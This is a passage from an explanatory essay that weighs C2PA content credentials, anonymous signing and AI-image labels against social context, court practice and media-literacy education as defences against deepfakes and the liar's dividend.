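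The extension is optional, and many photographers want the credit. The World Privacy Forum worries that products may override the privacy protections in the specification. It quotes C2PA's own harms modelling, an assessment of how people could misuse the standard. The assessors write that some governments may issue digital certificates to all citizens. If the law also required journalists to attach their identity to what they post, officials could use these certificates "to enforce suppression of speech". The assessors add that a tool could comply with the specification and still sell its users' information.

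C2PA's main technical safeguard is redaction, which lets someone remove sensitive statements, such as a location, from a manifest. The World Privacy Forum points out that some types of statement cannot be removed, and C2PA acknowledges in its harms modelling that redacted information may remain accessible in some cases. Removing the location also makes a witness's video less useful as evidence of what happened at a particular place.

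WITNESS examined these risks further in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) says that around thirty experts reviewed the work, which sets out seven scenarios of misuse. In one scenario described by Marks & Clerk, a government uses credentials to trace a documentary maker or social media creator who spoke against it. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* explains that the danger accumulates because each signed file can add to a profile of the person who made it. Checking a file can also expose viewers by leaving a record that they looked at it.

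These are scenarios, not documented cases, so they show what a hostile government could do but not how often it would happen. WITNESS also reaches a different conclusion from Stanley and Gillmor. It is a member of C2PA and has spent years arguing for human rights protections within it. Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the report, called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, and asked for safeguards while the system is still taking shape.

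Cryptography may provide one of those safeguards. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes ways to hide a signer's identity, from pseudonyms to full anonymity. Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft study, gives the example of a photographer who documents abuses under a hostile government. The photographer wants viewers to know which news agency the picture comes from, but not who took it. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a court or government could then force it to hand over the name.

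This is mathematically possible. In a ring signature, for example, the signer combines their own secret key with the public keys of everyone else in a group. Anyone can check that a member of the group signed the file, but nobody, including whoever set up the group, can work out which one. The protection covers only the signature, so a reflection in a window or a recognisable voice could still identify the photographer. Validators would also have to accept such signatures.

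Such a signature is persuasive because viewers already trust the group behind it. An agency photographer can stay anonymous and still rely on the agency's reputation. A bystander who belongs to no agency can also stay anonymous, but only the maker of their phone or camera app can vouch for the file.

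## Are social context and education a better answer?

Stanley and Gillmor think that people already rely mostly on reputation and other social cues to establish whether an image is genuine. They claim that authenticated media can still mislead, that people judge images by the circumstances around them, that people adapt to new kinds of fakes, and that public education would be a better investment than technology. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others, so each needs to be tested separately.

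### Real pictures with false claims

A signature can't control what someone chooses to film, which clips they release or how they edit them. Stanley and Gillmor call the choice of focus and framing "the ancient essence of storytelling". A genuine photo with a valid signature can also deceive people if its caption is false.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested how technical information about an image affects belief in the accompanying claim. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the US and the EU each judged 24 simulated social media posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One false post used a press photo to illustrate a story about an unknown species in Chernobyl.

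A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a third group, the researchers deliberately made a third of the labels wrong. The table compares the control group with the other two combined, except in the first row, which compares labelled with unlabelled images. The researchers report the figures used for that row, 84.9% correct with a label and 82.1% without. The other figures are estimates for a typical participant and post, based on the odds ratios in the researchers' statistical model.

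| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | About 3 points better |
| AI-generated | True | About 5 points worse |
| Human-made | False | About 3 points worse |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

People seem to have treated the label as a sign of whether the claim was true. It helped them reject false stories with AI images, but it also made them doubt true stories with AI images and believe false stories with human-made images. Overall, they became very slightly worse at telling true claims from false, with their score on a standard measure falling from 0.47 to 0.41, where zero means guessing. Even so, three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

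The experiment tested AI labels, so it does not show how people would react to a camera credential. Its result for false claims with human-made images is the most applicable. If people trust a picture more because it lacks an AI label, a badge confirming that it came from a camera could well increase their trust too, perhaps by more. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study of C2PA-like indicators in which participants confused the credibility of the media with that of the provenance information.

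Stanley and Gillmor's claim that authentication will not stop deception is therefore well supported. The experiment gives less support to the idea that authentication does more harm than good, since the effects were small and went in both directions. Höltervennhoff and colleagues even suggest exploring ways to certify authentic content, because people tend to doubt true news more readily than they believe false news.

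### Judging an image by its circumstances

Stanley and Gillmor want people to ask where an image came from, who posted it and when, and whether that person is credible or has a reason to lie. They also want people to consider how believable the content is and whether anyone disputes it. Newspapers still print photographs and lawyers still use them at trial, decades after Photoshop arrived. Stanley and Gillmor think this is largely because people ask such questions.

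Courts have the longest record of doing this. In *Deepest Fakes*, a George Washington Law Review article, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) argue that courts could cope even in the worst case, in which nobody can detect a fake by examining it. Courts already rely on witnesses, even though people are bad at spotting lies. In experiments, they correctly distinguish lies from truth only about 54% of the time.

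Courts once handled this problem by barring whole classes of witnesses, including criminal defendants and anyone with a stake in the outcome. From the 1840s, legislators in Britain and the US removed these bans one after another. Courts came to depend on cross-examination and on comparing each witness's story with the other evidence.

Photographs went through something similar. In 1882, Georgia's Supreme Court admitted a photo of a victim's cut throat because it could not imagine a "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". Yet in the 1860s the photographer William Mumler had produced portraits in which ghosts of the sitters' relatives seemed to float above them. Courts eventually came to treat a photograph much like a painting, requiring a witness to vouch for it. They also accept footage from, say, a bank's security camera if someone can explain why the system is reliable.

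Diamantis and colleagues give the example of a stranger who films her dog doing a trick and accidentally records a car crash behind it. AI could have generated the same video, but she has no motive to forge it, save it on her phone and then lie under oath about it.

The courts' record so far is fairly encouraging. In the commentary *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, Pfefferkorn (2025), a policy fellow at Stanford, reported that defendants and others had tried and failed to dismiss incriminating videos as deepfakes in Washington, Pennsylvania and California. In May 2025, the committee that advises on federal evidence rules decided that it didn't need to change them yet, though it drafted a new rule in case. Pfefferkorn still thought courts had sufficient tools in June 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026).

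Other cases are less comforting. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, by Heaton, Cleary and Navin, describes Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, in which plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted deepfake videos as real testimony. The judge grew suspicious because the witness's face hardly moved and the footage had strange cuts. A better fake would not have had those flaws, so the case is weak evidence of how well courts judge context. Digital forensics experts also warn that there are too few analysts to check suspect evidence, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025).

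New York's highest court went further in Matter of M.S., ruling that video clips lacked an adequate foundation because the original camera feed was unavailable and nobody had explained a significant part of the chain of custody. FindLaw reports that the court thought deepfakes made it risky to rely only on details that matched the circumstances. The court wanted a reliable history of the file, which is what a provenance record is meant to provide. Social context and authentication are therefore less opposed than Stanley and Gillmor suggest, since a signature can be one more piece of evidence for people to weigh.

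A social media feed is also very different from a courtroom. A trial has sworn witnesses, opposing lawyers and time, while someone scrolling through a feed typically spends a few seconds on each post. Experience in news doesn't always help people spot fakes. In August 2025 the television host Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, even though it carried a prominent AI label.

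### Better judgement or more doubt?

Stanley and Gillmor expect people to learn from experience. Voters may fall for something like the fake 2024 call in Joe Biden's voice that told New Hampshire residents not to vote, but after the first time they will be more suspicious. Diamantis and colleagues make a similar prediction, pointing out that people learned to distrust claims by strangers on the internet without giving up on written text.

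The comparison is reasonable, but plenty of people still believe false things they read online. Fakes also keep changing, so voters may repeatedly encounter kinds they haven't seen before. And people who have learned that deepfakes exist may become more suspicious of everything. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made viewers doubt the videos they saw, real or fake. A warning doesn't necessarily undo the effect of a fake either, since misinformation often continues to influence people after they accept a correction.

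This kind of doubt helps anyone caught on camera. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit, warned that it would grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. If they are right, the education that Stanley and Gillmor favour could make the problem worse, at least when it mainly teaches people that video can be fake.

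Politicians have begun to benefit from the liar's dividend by dismissing real footage as fake. Kellman (2025), in *Liar's dividend*, reports that when a reporter asked Donald Trump in September 2025 about footage of someone throwing something from a White House window, he replied that it was "probably AI", although his press team had already indicated that it was real. In 2026 the journalism institute Poynter wrote that politicians and even police had learned to dismiss real images this way. The website Metodo Viral describes the same problem during the Iranian protests that preceded the war of February 2026. It cites a video of a protester sitting in front of armed police, which The New York Times confirmed as authentic.

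Whether such denials work is less clear. In a series of experiments with over 15,000 Americans, politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* reports that this worked mostly when people read about the scandal, and much less when they saw it on video. The researchers' account for Brookings adds that even voters from the opposing party were susceptible. The weak effect for video supports Stanley and Gillmor, since it suggests that people don't abandon good evidence just because a politician denies it.

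Grohmann, Halle and Appel got a different result in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). They showed 182 participants, most of them students in Germany, a real video of one of two US state politicians slurring through a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology. They were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

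The gap is large, but belief in the deepfake story accounted for only about a sixth of it. Much of the rest may come from the apology, which admits the misconduct. The earlier video experiments compared a false denial with silence, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Grohmann and colleagues found no direct drop in trust in the media, although participants who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less.

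Diamantis and colleagues are untroubled by growing doubt about recordings. If the public comes to distrust them, they think jurors should bring that distrust to court and demand more evidence before believing a recording. Some parties can produce more evidence, but a bystander who filmed the police may have only the video. General distrust would hurt this witness just as a missing credential would, and Stanley and Gillmor's account of adaptation doesn't resolve this problem.

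### Does media-literacy teaching work?

If people continue to fall for fakes, Stanley and Gillmor want more investment in public education and media literacy. Trials give this some support. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) cites an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations for media-literacy training, meaning the average trained person does better than about 64% of untrained people.

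In an experiment, Geissler and colleagues gave 1,200 Americans either no training or one of five short lessons on AI images. The lessons were written tips, the same tips with pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. The lessons improved people's ability to recognise AI images by up to 13 percentage points without making them more suspicious of real ones.

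*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute session in which an expert taught 32 US intelligence analysts to spot signs of AI generation, such as waxy skin, garbled text and impossible shadows. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4 points for the increase.

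Most of the gain came from real photographs, which the analysts had often mistaken for fakes. Their accuracy on these rose by 14 points, while the 4-point gain on AI images could easily have been chance. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that education breeds distrust, because several earlier courses had made people worse at recognising real images. One made people nearly 20 points better at spotting AI faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. But the analysts improved mainly on portraits, and they took their second test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

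A bigger problem is that both trials mostly taught people to look for visual flaws. Better image generators leave fewer flaws, so these lessons could quickly go out of date. Stanley and Gillmor's objection to detection software applies here too, since forgers can learn to remove whatever people look for.

The education that best fits their essay would teach people to investigate sources and motives, which should remain useful however good the fakes become. But Kamali and colleagues report that general programmes of this kind have had limited success. Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell true from false news by 26.5%, but the effect faded, and the tips did not work for people who used little social media. Another study found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. This is a problem for teaching people to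 investigate sources, because an ordinary person who wonders where a video came from will probably start with a search.

Years of teaching in school might achieve more than a page of tips, though these trials don't test that. They also don't compare the costs of teaching and authentication, so the claim that education is the better investment is still a guess.

### Where context runs out

Viewers have the least context when an unknown witness is the first to post a video. The witness has no reputation, and nobody has had time to confirm or dispute the video. Reporters may later find other footage or visit the scene, but people have to make some decisions before then.

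In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. The real earthquake made the fake more believable. Signing would not necessarily have helped, because a real photo from a passer-by would probably have been unsigned too. Inspecting the bridge was sensible, but it took time and disrupted the railway.

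Pfefferkorn agrees with the Princeton professor Zeynep Tufekci that many settings, from private dealings to financial markets, need a firmer way to establish authenticity. Markets can react before anyone has checked a picture, as when a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon made share prices dip. Pfefferkorn accepts that technical standards cannot change people who don't care whether something is real. She still considers them crucial because they give everyone else a way to push back against politicians who try to dictate what is true.

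When decisions are automated, there may be no person to judge the context. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, argues that AI systems handling matters such as insurance claims should work from authenticated images. He cites an industry report in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, but only 32% felt very confident that they could detect deepfakes. He also cites a forecast in which 27% of organisations expect AI to make decisions mainly without human involvement by 2028.

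Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells authentication, so he has an interest in the answer. His argument is still a good one for insurance, because an insurer can require customers to use a particular app. That would be hard to require of someone filming a police officer. But a signed photo of a dent does not prove how the dent got there, so a person or program would still need to check the claim against other records.

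The two remedies can be used together, and the four security agencies already recommend both. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to teach users that an AI label indicates an image's origin, not whether a claim is true. They also call for research into whether this would prevent the side effects they found. As more phones sign photos by default, media-literacy courses will have to explain credentials anyway, including to people who would never have chosen to use them.
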